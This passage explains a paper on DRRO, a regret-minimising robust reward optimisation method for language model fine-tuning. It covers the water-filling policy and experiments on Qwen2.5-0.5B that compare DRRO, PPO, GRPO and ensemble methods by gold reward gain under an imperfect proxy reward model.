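$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\delta\max_y\pi(y).$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, regardless of which response it favours. To maximise regret, the adversary adds the whole budget to the response with the highest value of $\hat r(y)-\delta\pi(y)$, a response that scores well but that the policy gives too rarely. The worst-case regret is

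$$\delta+\max_y\{\hat r(y)-\delta\pi(y)\}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r].$$

The table compares three policies when the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 and $\delta=1$.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

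The best policy for regret has a "water-filling" form. Each response below the top one gets probability $(\hat r(y)-t)/\delta$ if its score is above a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. In the example, the threshold is 0.25. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses get nonzero probability. As the budget grows without limit, the policy approaches equal probability for every possible response, and a language model following it would produce almost entirely nonsense. The theory has no reference policy to prevent this.

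The paper proves that when the reward model ranks all responses correctly, minimising regret, as DRRO does, earns at least as much true reward as maximising the worst-case value. Random label flips roughly meet this condition when data is plentiful, because they shrink the gaps between rewards but usually preserve the order. However, if the ranking is correct, always giving the top-ranked response earns even more, so the theorem supports DRRO over a more cautious method but doesn't show that caution is useful.

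### DRRO compared with standard tuning

A language model can't list every possible response, so DRRO samples 16 for each prompt and adds a bonus to their scores. The bonus is larger for responses that score well and that the policy gives less often. The rest of training follows GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In the best-performing version, the budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

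The experiments tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on HH prompts. A small reward model supplied the training scores, and a larger "gold" reward model evaluated the results. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest five-run average gain in gold score during training, with the small model's score and the KL divergence at the same point. For the ensemble methods, five other small reward models supplied the scores.

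| Method | Peak gold gain | Training score gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Optimizing the worst-case value performed worst, as expected from the argument that it is too cautious. DRRO beat GRPO only when it spread the bonus over several responses and let the budget grow. The simpler version did slightly worse than both PPO and GRPO. The best version's settings came from a grid search, so its result may overstate how well it performs. PPO and GRPO also ran without their usual KL penalty, so the table doesn't show whether DRRO beats standard tuning with a well-chosen KL coefficient $\beta$.

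The variance penalty in the ensemble test had a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to $\beta_r=0.5$. It did only slightly better than the mean. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is less informative because their scores came from a different reward model.

DRRO's advantage depended on the quality of the reward model. The methods performed similarly when the training reward model agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, and differed more when it agreed on only 73.6%.

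None of these tests added wrong labels. The gold model labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the small model, so the remaining errors come from the small model's limits and from responses unlike its training data. The paper suggests setting the initial budget from the difference between the two models' scores. Label noise would increase that budget only if the gold model were free of it. In these experiments the gold model was fine-tuned on HH, so any systematic errors it learned from HH's labels would count as correct.
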